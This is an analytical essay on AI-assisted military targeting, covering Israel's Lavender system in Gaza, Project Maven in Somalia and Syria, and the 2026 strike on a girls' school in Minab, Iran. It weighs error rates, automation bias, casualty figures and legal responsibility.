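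Wolf suggests giving reviewers either a feature that the software has not used or enough of the underlying data to judge whether its output looks plausible. The check for men is one such feature, but a poor one. Reviewers' selection, training, working hours and time per case also affect how many mistakes they find. Reviewers may also have to correct bias in the software. If the fighters in the training data come mostly from one ethnic group, the software may treat that group's appearance or dress as a sign of being a fighter, and a reviewer who trusts the software too much will pass the bias on.

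For the last stage, **identification and location**, Wolf's precautions are to choose features closely tied to the person, require a closer match, and find out how often the software reports that someone is at home when they are elsewhere. A phone is less closely tied to a person than a face is, because it can be lent. Requiring a closer match will miss some real targets. The two families in the building that the air force bombed at 3 a.m. needed a precaution at this stage, because even a perfect review of the targeted man's file would not have shown that he had left. A phone that has changed hands can cause errors at two stages, first by getting the new owner marked as a target and then by leading the bomb to his home.

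### Mistaken targets and accepted deaths

Most of the civilian deaths that the officers describe would have happened even if Lavender had never made a mistake. Two of Abraham's sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed officers to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In the past it had accepted no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking members. It several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians to kill a battalion or brigade commander. For comparison, +972 Magazine cites Peter Gersten, an American general in the campaign against Islamic State, who said that the US limit was typically zero civilian deaths for a low-level commander and would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden.

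The officers said the army attacked men at home because they were easier to find there. To save expensive bombs, it attacked junior militants with unguided ones, which could bring down the whole house.

One officer, A., gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians in it. If 100 strikes hit houses like that, 10 per cent of the targeted men were wrongly marked, and everyone inside died, the 90 strikes on real militants would kill 900 civilians and the ten mistaken strikes would kill 110, counting the wrongly marked men. Preventing every mistaken strike would save those 110 people, about 11 per cent of the 1,010 civilian dead. The other 900 would still die because people decided to attack homes, to use bombs that destroy them, and to accept ten civilian deaths for one junior militant.

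The military disputes this account. It told +972 Magazine that it examines each target individually and does not attack when the expected civilian harm is excessive.

If the officers are right, the software still contributed to those 900 deaths because it made so many strikes possible. In earlier wars, officers had to establish that a person was a senior commander, where he lived and when he was at home, a long process they could complete for only a few dozen people. Permission to kill 20 civilians alongside any junior militant would have had limited effect if the army could not find junior militants, but Lavender supplied names and "Where's Daddy?" indicated when to attack.

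A different program estimated how many civilians would be in the house, and it also made technical errors. According to +972 Magazine's sources, it took the number of residents before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had supposedly left. If half were thought to have left, a house of ten was counted as a house of five. To save time, the army did not watch the homes to check. One source recalled bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding in it. An officer could therefore approve a strike because the estimated civilian deaths were within the limit, and kill far more people than the limit allowed.

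Much of the early destruction had little to do with Lavender. +972 Magazine reported that by 11 October, before the army approved wholesale use of Lavender, 1,329 of the 2,687 targets the army had bombed were what it called "power targets". These include high-rises and public buildings, and three sources said the army hit them to make civilians put pressure on Hamas. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, said in +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* that the technology is problematic, but that people decide how to use it.

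### Did the software reduce errors?

Cross-checking can prevent some mistakes. An analyst with a single informant's report might confuse a militant with a neighbour of the same name, and a system that also holds phone records and images could reveal the mismatch. The Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, whose defence Elliott summarises, say that tools like Lavender and the Gospel are used only at a very early stage. More senior intelligence officers and legal advisers then examine the recommendations, and Mimran says that these reviewers sometimes send recommendations back.

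B. had a low opinion of his own part in the process, but he made a different argument for the software. He trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. His argument deserves serious consideration because the alternative to Lavender in October 2023 was the judgement of people who were grieving and angry.

To show that the software reduced errors, the military would have to compare it with analysts assessing the same kind of people without it. The public evidence contains no such comparison, since the sample of several hundred gives an accuracy only for Lavender. A lower error rate can also produce more errors in total if the list is longer. If analysts working by hand marked 500 people and got 20 per cent wrong, they would make 100 mistakes, while a list of 37,000 with half that error rate would contain 3,700. The longer list would also contain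 33,300 correct names instead of 400, which is a large military gain. Accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether that gain justifies the additional mistakes.

Cross-checking also works only if the sources are independent. When a militant gives his phone to his brother, the call records, location data and group chats all come from that phone, and all point to the brother. An analyst sees three kinds of intelligence agree because of one mistake, much as the officers on the Vincennes heard one false identification from several colleagues.

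Elliott doubts that careful review was possible at the speed of the campaign. The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, and Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any one time. If each target went to one lawyer, that leaves nearly 17 minutes per target. That is little time to judge whether civilian deaths would be excessive, but it is 50 times the 20 seconds that B. spent on a name. Those 100 hours also came before the wholesale use of Lavender, so the figures are evidence of general haste but only weak evidence about the software.

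In a comment on Elliott's article, a former military lawyer named Cox objected that an army does not need a lawyer to review every target, and that accounts from unnamed sources should be treated with extreme caution. Cox thinks it is just as reasonable to conclude that the Israeli military used technology to improve its targeting and reduce harm. Elliott had also criticised Fire Factory, another Israeli tool, for merging developing targets and choosing weapons, tasks he thinks separate staffs should handle. Cox replied that intelligence and operations staff work closely together for good reason, and that separating them would put more civilians at risk.

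Cox is persuasive about the lawyers. The warning about unnamed sources is also fair, since one outlet chose and interviewed them. But the six officers gave broadly consistent accounts of the procedure, and some defended it. The Jerusalem Post relays a press report that senior officers also debated the quality of the intelligence AI gathered and whether AI's recommendations received enough scrutiny. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, accepts that AI could refine targeting but judges that its use in Gaza has been more about speed than accuracy.

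The best test would be to find out whom the strikes killed. Israeli intelligence used to do this after attacks on individuals, partly by listening to relatives' phone calls. +972 Magazine's sources say that, to save time, the army dropped these checks for junior militants marked with AI, and often did not know whether the target himself had died. If they are right, the army lacks the records it would need to show that the software reduced its errors.

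## Project Maven and civilian deaths in Somalia

Researchers outside the US military had been recording air strikes and civilian deaths in Somalia for years before American forces there began using AI to search for targets, so they can make a before-and-after comparison that is missing for Gaza. The AI came from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. In the two years after US forces began using it in Somalia, reported civilian deaths from alleged US strikes were more than three times as high as in the two years before. But the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in 2017, which makes the increase hard to interpret.

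### From marked-up video to a targeting system

Maven began as a way to search drone footage. In the interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a history of the programme, describes five people watching drone video all day and still missing a lot. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, wanted software to do the first search. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of Manson's book, Kraus (2026) recounts that one of Cukor's colleagues paid a start-up $120,000 to demonstrate a model that put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The deputy defence secretary approved the project in April 2017 and wanted it in the field by the end of the year.

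In computer vision, developers train a network on many images until it can mark similar objects in new ones. Maven's first models examined each frame of video separately, so they might recognise a car in one frame and miss it in the next. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the markers flickered on and off and distracted the people watching. The team also had to choose between drawing a box around an object and covering it with a blob, but a blob could hide whatever a person was carrying on their shoulder.

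Project Maven sent its models to Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces, in December 2017. Manson says the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there "wouldn't ruffle so many feathers", and partly because someone on the project knew a commander. The operators found the software useless and disconnected it. Maven then sent a contractor who understood drone video to work alongside them, and they gradually began to use the software as a decision aid. During one live raid, an algorithm marked a person hiding in bushes whom none of the human analysts had seen.

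Google supplied some of the early algorithms but decided not to renew its contract after its employees protested in 2018. Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company, to build a single platform for viewing all the intelligence. The platform became the Maven Smart System, which by 2026 took in about 179 data feeds and had users in every US combatant command. The Pentagon made it a permanent programme in March 2026, and it supported almost all US strikes in that year's war with Iran, according to *America’s AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), an opinion article.

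### Where a person decides

The Maven Smart System covers much more of the targeting process than the software in Somalia did. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) traces how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed it. The software highlights images that may show a target, and an intelligence analyst reviews them. Staff locate each target, determine whether they may lawfully attack it, rank the targets by priority, and assign each one to a unit that can fire. The system sends the request up the chain of command for approval and afterwards stores the damage assessment.

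An early test in 2020 used a human-in-the-loop design. An AI program scanned satellite images of a training area and suggested a decommissioned tank as a target. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) reports that soldiers confirmed the choice before the system sent a message to a rocket launcher.

The developers' diagram of the decision process showed a person involved at six points. Manson found, from reporting in 2023 and 2024, that computers were replacing people at three of them and that a person was becoming a supervisor at one. A commander still made the final decision to strike, but how much that decision adds depends on what happened at the other points. If software identified the vehicle, checked the surroundings and chose the weapon, the commander may be the first person with an opportunity to object. Had a different person done each task,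 any of them might have objected before the commander was asked to approve the strike.

The army also wants to make these decisions much faster. Its goal is for firing units to make 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to attack. Probasco reports that about 20 people using the system matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people split the 1,000 decisions equally, with one person on each, they would have 72 seconds per decision. That is longer than the 20 seconds Israeli officers described spending on a name from Lavender, but in practice several people have to look at each target, so each person would have less time.

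One officer told Manson about agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." More recently, adding large language models raised the number of targets the system can process from around 1,000 a day to 5,000, according to GZERO Media (2026), where Manson warns that people are becoming less able to cross-check.

### How often the software was right

According to Kraus, more than half of the detections that Maven's early models made in Somalia were wrong. Manson also reports that the first generation was less than 30 per cent accurate, and at times less than 10 per cent, in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, though these figures are not specific to Somalia.

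Figures published in 2024 were better. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reported that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time and Maven about 60 per cent, falling to 30 per cent in snow. These figures are out of date because developers have retrained the models repeatedly, sometimes overnight during the war in Ukraine. Probasco describes soldiers who noticed the software getting worse as the weather changed and had its developers improve it. But the public can't easily check how much Maven has improved. The programme has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, and Manson was still asking in 2026 for concrete examples of where the algorithms are reliable and where they are not.

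The figures also measure different things. The 2024 figures appear to give the share of tanks that Maven recognised, while the Somalia figure gives the share of Maven's markers that were wrong. As with the scores for suspected fighters, software can find most of its targets even if most of what it flags is wrong.

The benefit of the software depends on how people use it. If a soldier and the software both search all the footage, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they will miss only about 6 per cent of tanks (0.16 × 0.40). If the soldier looks only at what the software has marked, they will find just half of the tanks (0.60 × 0.84). The first arrangement finds far more tanks but takes more of the soldier's time and produces more false alarms to check. The same reasoning applies to searching for civilians near a target, although accuracy may be quite different for people on foot than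 for tanks.

### Strikes and deaths before and after

In November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm, published an analysis of the Somalia strikes by the journalist Namir Shabibi. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) concludes that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion, and Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* cites the same minimum of 79 deaths after Maven's arrival. The deaths per strike and the changes in the table follow from those figures.

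| | Two years before December 2017 | Two years after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 | 2.4 times |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 | 3.2 times |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 | 1.3 times |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 | At least 1.4 times |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. If each strike had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes therefore account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher number of deaths per strike accounts for the other 19.

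The higher rate is also weaker evidence than it looks. About nine of 64 strikes (one in seven) harmed civilians before Maven's arrival, and about 31 of 153 (one in five) did afterwards. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, a gap at least this wide would still occur by chance roughly one time in four. The increase in the number of strikes, however, is much too large to be due to chance. The strikes that harmed civilians did not become deadlier, killing about 2.7 civilians each before Maven's arrival and no more than about 2.6 afterwards.

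The counts are uncertain. Several foreign forces operate in Somalia, and New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that broad criteria risk attributing other countries' attacks to the United States. Narrow criteria could miss US strikes, since the US has a history of passing off its covert strikes as someone else's. *Appendix A* (2023), compiled from Airwars' records for a law journal article, lists 329 likely US strikes up to August 2022. US Africa Command, which runs American operations in Somalia, had claimed 245 of them.

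Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that US actions have killed between 91 and 167 civilians since 2007. The two minimums in the comparison total 104 for only four years, so they probably include allegations that Airwars leaves out of this stricter estimate. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism gathered much of the information on strikes before 2019, and the change of researchers partway through the second period could have affected what was recorded.

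The official figures are far lower. In early 2020 Africa Command maintained that more than a decade of air strikes and raids had caused only two civilian casualties in Somalia, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. But The Intercept (2020) found that the command's own internal documents listed seven reports of attacks in the first half of 2019 that had allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. Using only the deaths the military accepts would therefore remove nearly all the data without making the comparison more reliable.

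### What else changed in 2017

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Donald Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Previously, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that a strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began using private contractors more. Shabibi acknowledges all of this, and also that the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

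These changes could explain the whole pattern, even if Maven had no effect on the danger of a strike. Suppose that 38 of the 64 earlier strikes took place under the strict rules and killed an average of 0.3 civilians each, and that the other 26 took place after the rules changed and killed an average of 0.52 each. The earlier strikes would then have killed about 25 civilians. At the same average of 0.52, the 153 later strikes would have killed about 80. These figures for the two sets of rules are invented, but they reproduce the real totals almost exactly. Looser rules would also be expected to lead to more strikes.

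The timing of Maven's arrival is also a problem. Operators disconnected the software at first, so some of the 153 strikes probably took place while nobody was using it. Airwars' counts fit a change of president at least as well as they fit the arrival of Maven. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives 276 strikes and ground operations during Trump's first term, compared with 67 under the two previous presidents combined.

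Maven could still have contributed by supplying more targets, as Lavender seems to have done on a much larger scale. But Maven was an early tool and most of its detections were wrong, so it may not have found many additional targets in Somalia.

Supporters of Maven could argue instead that even more people would have died under the looser rules without it. One member of the Maven team claimed that ten civilians killed by a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021, in which Maven played no part, would have lived if the project had not been delayed. A Palantir spokesperson told The Intercept and Airwars that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somalia figures neither support nor rule out the argument that Maven prevented deaths there. They also concern only the early video software, since the army did not begin testing the Maven Smart System for targeting until 2020.

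### The vehicle at Barisha

In one case, a journalist has connected a Maven detection to particular deaths. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, a village in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a 35-year-old farm worker named Barakat home after a day at an olive press.

Most of the American surveillance focused on the compound. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Airwars version of the article, recounts from Manson's book that Maven detected a vehicle the human observers had missed. The ground commander then called in an attack. Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the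 American broadcaster NPR, but never released the results.

The software correctly detected a vehicle here. A marker on a vehicle does not show who is inside or where they are going, so a person had to judge that the vehicle was a threat. In the terms used earlier, software had automated part of the analysis and the commander made the choice.

Yet the detection probably mattered a great deal, because the three men might have driven home if the software had missed the vehicle as the observers did. The same ability had impressed the operators in Somalia when an algorithm found the person in the bushes. Better detection gives a commander more people and vehicles to make decisions about, and during a raid there may be no time to learn anything else about them. A more accurate detector would also have marked the vehicle. Information about who the men were, or a rule requiring such information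 before an attack, could have saved them.

Official statements about AI rarely allow this kind of tracing. In February 2024 the US launched more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria. Bloomberg's *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes* quotes a US official, Schuyler Moore, confirming that machine learning had helped narrow down the targets. According to Airwars, Iraq's government said the places hit included civilian sites. Moore's confirmation covers the operation as a whole, so it doesn't show whether the software helped select any particular building.

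### Records that would separate the causes

To find out what Maven did in Somalia, investigators would need a record of each strike showing whether the software was running, whether its detection first drew attention to the target, what people checked afterwards, which rules applied, who approved the attack and whom it killed. These details would help distinguish between the possible causes of civilian deaths, because each cause would leave different evidence.

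| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Maven marked the wrong people or vehicles | More civilian harm in strikes that began with a Maven detection than in others under the same rules |
| Maven found more targets | Many additional strikes that began with a Maven detection, with about the usual harm per strike |
| Looser rules | More strikes or more harm from the date of the rule change, including where nobody used Maven |
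| Approval by lower-ranking officers | More harm in strikes they approved than in similar ones approved higher up |
| More thorough recording by outsiders | A rise in outside reports but not in complete military records |

Some of this work could begin with public data. The rules were loosened before Maven arrived, so researchers could compare strikes from the months between the two events with later strikes, all under the looser rules. There may be too few strikes in those months to give a firm answer, but the comparison would be fairer than one that mixes two sets of rules.

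The military could conduct a better study. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, so analysts with access to the records could compare places that received it early with places that received it late, checking that the rules were the same and that crews were actually using it. They would also have to count attacks that never happened, because a list of strikes would omit successes such as a crew holding fire after Maven showed a child near the target.

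At least some of the necessary records exist. The Intercept (2023) published the Pentagon's investigation of the April 2018 strike that killed the woman and child. Congress also requires a yearly report on civilian harm. In the one released in August 2026, the U.S. accepted that two strikes in Yemen had killed more than 140 civilians (Airwars, *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes*, 2026). People who defend the Maven Smart System on accountability grounds told Manson that it tags every piece of data so that an investigator can trace a decision. If they are right, the Pentagon could also state in the yearly report whether an AI detection led to each strike.

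## The strike on the school in Minab

US forces were using the Maven Smart System when the war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. That morning, a US missile hit a girls' primary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and by most counts killed at least 150 people. Officials familiar with the military's inquiry trace the strike to an old record that described the school as part of a naval base. American analysts had reviewed the site several times, and one of them had noticed the mistake about seven years earlier.

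### The attack and the dead

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stands on the same block as buildings of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps navy, a major target of the American campaign. The attack came on a Saturday morning during lessons, with about 260 pupils present, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes satellite images with signs of at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres.

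The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States at fault. The newspaper separately analyzed satellite images and found precision hits on the school and at least six Revolutionary Guard buildings. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, reviewed the images and called all the hits "picture perfect". It therefore seems that the missile hit the building planners had selected, and that the error was in selecting it.

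President Donald Trump had blamed Iran. *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026) quotes an official who called the strike a "targeting error" by US forces, which had mistaken the school for part of the base. In May a congressman asked Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the campaign, to acknowledge responsibility. Cooper replied only that the United States does not deliberately target civilians, according to News Times (2026).

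The death toll is disputed. In RIA Novosti's *Хегсет* (2026), an Iranian government spokeswoman says 182 people died, of whom 168 were pupils and 14 were teachers and other staff. Stewart and Zengerle (2026) of Reuters cite Iranian officials who put the total at more than 175. In a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), 25 US senators also give a total of at least 175, but say only about 120 were children. Common Dreams reports 156 dead and 95 wounded, and CBS News reports about 150 dead.

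The lowest figure, 58, is far below these. Iran Prism, an anonymous website hostile to the Iranian government, reports that the human rights group Hengaw had confirmed that many victims by name after three weeks. A count of names is a minimum, because some victims may take much longer to identify. But the agreement among the higher totals is weaker evidence than it looks, since several come from Iranian officials.

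### How the school stayed on the target list

In satellite images from 2013, the school building and the naval base form a single compound. By 2016 a fence divided them and the school had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Gizmodo, however, cites a report that puts the separation roughly 15 years ago.

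The US military develops its targets from an official database called MIDB, which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people entering changes by hand. The Defense Intelligence Agency oversees both MIDB and its automated replacement, which is years behind schedule. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation into what happened to the Minab entry. In 2019 an analyst noticed that a site listed as a naval facility had changed, and recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to MIDB. The information never reached commanders.

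Analysts reviewed the building several more times but did not update the database. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, US Senator Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target".

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) draws on former military leaders to describe the normal process for choosing and reviewing targets. Planners choose fixed sites such as the Minab base well in advance, from a list that Central Command maintains and military lawyers examine. Reviewers look at each target again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they notice something odd, they can request a check by computer-vision software, which compares satellite images to look for changes. It is unclear whether anyone requested that check for Minab.

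Commanders can also ask for target vetting, an optional step that checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but whether it started the vetting process is unclear.

In July 2026, new reports suggested that some of the people involved knew the records were old. The senators' letter mentions allegations that the targeting system contained warnings about dated intelligence and that staff ignored them for "expediency". The New Arab, citing CNN, reported that analysts had been unable to update all the information before the strikes began. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened: "It was obviously old info." If staff did ignore the warnings, the use of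 old data was both an oversight and a risk that someone chose to take.

### What part AI played

Officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they attributed to "human error in wartime". Albergotti's sources agree, saying that the US military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab base had probably been on a list for many years. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, an anonymous commentator called dolos thinks the whole compound entered the database when the school building was still part of the base.

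The dates support this account, because the building stopped being part of the base before Project Maven began in 2017. But the former officers mostly described how the US normally chooses targets and did not claim to have seen the Minab file. The officials who blamed human error spoke anonymously while the inquiry was still under way.

Critics of AI targeting point to the campaign's speed, the number of targets and automation bias. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, who fears that approval could become "a mere formality" as people come to rely on the machine. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth in March to ask how much the military had used AI in the strikes. There is little public evidence of what the software did with the Minab entry. Klare writes that, by Central Command's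 preliminary assessment, the school had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision, but also calls AI's role in the strike unclear.

Both accounts could be true. Suppose a person entered the compound in the database in 2010, and in 2026 software retrieved the entry, ranked it as a priority and matched it with a missile. A person would have made the original mistake, but the software would have put it in front of an officer on the first day of the war. An article in Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, also warns against separating "human error" from AI, because these systems shape how people process intelligence and reach decisions. A human planner using the same database might also have selected the building, so proof that software retrieved the entry would not show that the school would have been spared without it.

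Albergotti argues that AI could have prevented the strike because it can take in far more information than the existing human-led process. This is plausible if the software is used to search for civilians. If its users had asked only for naval targets, the same software could have retrieved the old entry faster.

### More than a thousand targets in a day

Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours and enabled US forces to hit more than 1,000 targets. That is about 42 an hour, slightly more than the 36 an hour that Israel's air force reported for its first 100 hours in Gaza. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets hit by US forces in the first 38 days, an average of 342 a day.

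Accounts of the software's contribution differ. According to The Decoder, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day with the help of Claude, Anthropic's language model. Albergotti describes a smaller role for Claude, saying that it scanned and summarised documents, while Maven itself could suggest and rank targets. Cooper said in March that AI tools let commanders "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react".

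The rate of one strike every 86 seconds does not show how long reviewers had for each target, because much of the list existed before the war and staff could have checked it in advance. Cooper told senators that the campaign's results came from "months of careful planning", according to the transcript in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Posture of United States Central Command* (2026).

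Suppose that checking one fixed site against recent images and public sources takes two hours. Checking 1,000 targets would take 2,000 hours, which 50 analysts could complete in a 40-hour week. Checking 13,000 would take them 13 weeks. If the two-hour estimate is about right, the US could probably have rechecked its first day's targets during the planning. Rechecking every target for the whole campaign would have been much harder, particularly those that software found only after the war had started.

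The military may not have had 50 suitable people to spare. Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

Even if AI never misidentifies anything, it makes a shortage of checkers more serious, because it lets a small staff plan many more strikes while someone still has to check that each building is what the record says it is. The speed of the war cannot fully explain the error at Minab, because analysts had seven years to correct the entry. It better explains why nobody caught the error in the final days, if it is true that analysts ran out of time to update the records.

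### Why repeated reviews changed nothing

A review reduces the risk of a mistaken strike only if the reviewer is less likely to approve a wrong record than a correct one. A reviewer who checks the statement that a building belongs to a naval base against the database it came from will approve it whether or not it is true. Albergotti similarly argues that, in the final review before the strike, reviewers with outdated information had little reason to doubt that the area was military unless they compared current satellite photographs with older ones.

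In a hypothetical list of 1,000 targets, ten are civilian buildings with outdated labels. If a reviewer looks at fresh evidence and catches eight of every ten errors, two remain after the first review. If two more reviewers do the same and their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that any error remains is less than one in ten. But if all three reviewers check only the database that contains the outdated labels, all ten errors remain. Each file then carries three approvals, which may well lead the next reader to trust it more.

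The result is the same whether a machine or a person reads the entry first. If software retrieves the old entry and an officer then compares it with the same database, the officer's agreement adds no evidence that the entry is correct. The Vincennes and Patriot crews had the same difficulty, but the people who reviewed the Minab entry had years rather than minutes to check it.

The 2019 analyst made an independent check by examining the site itself, saw that it no longer matched its description, and reached the right conclusion. But the organisation had no reliable way of getting that judgement to the people who chose the targets. Turse quotes Bryant, who directed thousands of air strikes before he advised the Pentagon, as saying that images and initial intelligence are "just the start" of a targeter's work.

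On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their warning, although lack of time was probably only part of the problem, because an officer with a whole afternoon but only the old record would also have approved the strike.

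### Whether an automated check would have caught it

The school was easy to find because it had a website, had been online for years, and appeared in Iranian business listings. Gizmodo cites a Washington Post journalist who noticed that colourful murals had been visible on Google Earth for at least eight years. Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

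Whether this would have worked depends on what the software compared. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the US used seven-year-old imagery. An image from 2019 would have been taken after the fence and murals appeared. Software that looked only for changes between 2019 and 2026 could therefore have found little difference, even though the site had been a school the whole time. The site's label was wrong, in addition to the image being old.

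| Automated check | What it could have found | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Search maps, websites and listings | A school at or near the target | Many schools are not listed, and an enemy could list a false one |
| Compare a current image with one from 2013 | A new fence and a separate entrance | Military sites gain fences and gates too |
| Compare a current image with one from 2019 | Perhaps nothing | The school was already there in both |
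| Identify the type of building in a current image | Murals and other signs of a school | Schools without such signs look like other buildings |
| Check the date of the record | An entry many years old | Staff may ignore the warning if many entries are old |

A search of public sources would probably have flagged this school, since journalists found it that way. Analysts would also have had time to check the results of such searches. Suppose software searches for all 1,000 targets in the earlier example, finds eight of the ten mislabelled buildings, and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 990. Analysts would have to check about 58 targets instead of 1,000. At an hour each, eight people could do this within a working day.

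The failure to flag the two buildings would be more dangerous if staff took the absence of a flag as proof that a target was military. This automation bias would be particularly dangerous in places with few online records, such as poor rural districts, where a school may have no website and a clinic may occupy an ordinary house.

Someone also has to act on the flag. If staff did ignore the existing warnings about old intelligence, they might have ignored one more. If a flagged target stays on the list until someone removes it, busy staff will tend to leave it there. The system could instead suspend the target until someone records newer evidence that it is military, so that it isn't attacked if nobody acts. Some real military targets would then escape the first wave, and their crews may move weapons before the next one. For a building that the US had known about for over a decade, that drawback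 seems small next to the risk of striking a school.

After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced an initiative on AI agents, which The Decoder describes as a step toward automated checking. The 2019 analyst already had a digital tool, so more software will help only if it can write to the database that planners use.

### Who had a duty to check

The naval buildings were lawful targets, but the school was not. Washington Examiner's *Iran school allegedly hit by US was on active missile site* (2026) quotes Cooper as saying that the school was on an "active IRGC cruise missile base". Even if that is accurate, a school does not lose its protection because of what is next to it. The base would matter more if the missile had been aimed at a military building and the blast had reached the school, because lawyers would then ask whether the expected harm to the children was excessive.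 Since the missile apparently hit the building that planners had selected, the main legal question is whether the US did everything feasible to verify the target.

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) concludes from the reported use of outdated intelligence that the military did not take all practicable precautions. Sarah Yager, the group's Washington director, said the findings could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake". An analysis in Lawfare, an American legal publication, adds that failing to keep no-strike lists up to date could itself breach the law. The site in Minab was fixed, the planning took weeks or months, and an internet search would have found the school. These facts weaken a possible defence of the military, that no army can re-examine every building on a list of thousands and the law asks only for what is practicable.

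Proving that anyone committed a crime is harder. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis in the journal Just Security, compares prosecution under the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, with prosecution under Article 92 of the US military's criminal code. Under the Rome Statute, a prosecutor would have to show intent. In a passage quoted by the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money (2026), Orenstein considers Article 92 more realistic because it requires "only proof that a legal duty existed and was culpably neglected".

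Even that may be hard to prove against any one person. An analyst noticed the school but used the wrong tool, later reviewers left the entry alone, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied it, and Central Command turned it into coordinates. Each could say that checking was someone else's job. Orenstein published the analysis in March, before the allegation that staff had ignored warnings for expediency. If investigators confirm that allegation, it would be much better evidence of neglect than staff not knowing that a record was old.

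The article in Völkerrechtsblog argues that an army using AI decision support must also take precautions to ensure that the system is accurate and reliable. For a case like Minab, this duty would have to cover the data as well as the model. If entries in the database are wrong, a program that retrieves them perfectly will still return wrong information, and testing its accuracy against the same database will not reveal the errors.

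### The inquiry and Central Command's response

The military had not published its inquiry by 20 October 2026, when Hegseth told reporters that the inquiry was still going on and that the results would come out "when the time comes". The senators' letter cites reports that investigators had submitted their work in April. Stewart and Zengerle report that Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was complex but nearing its end, and that "transparency is important". Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relays a report that the inquiry had been nearly finished for months and that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the 3 November elections at the earliest.

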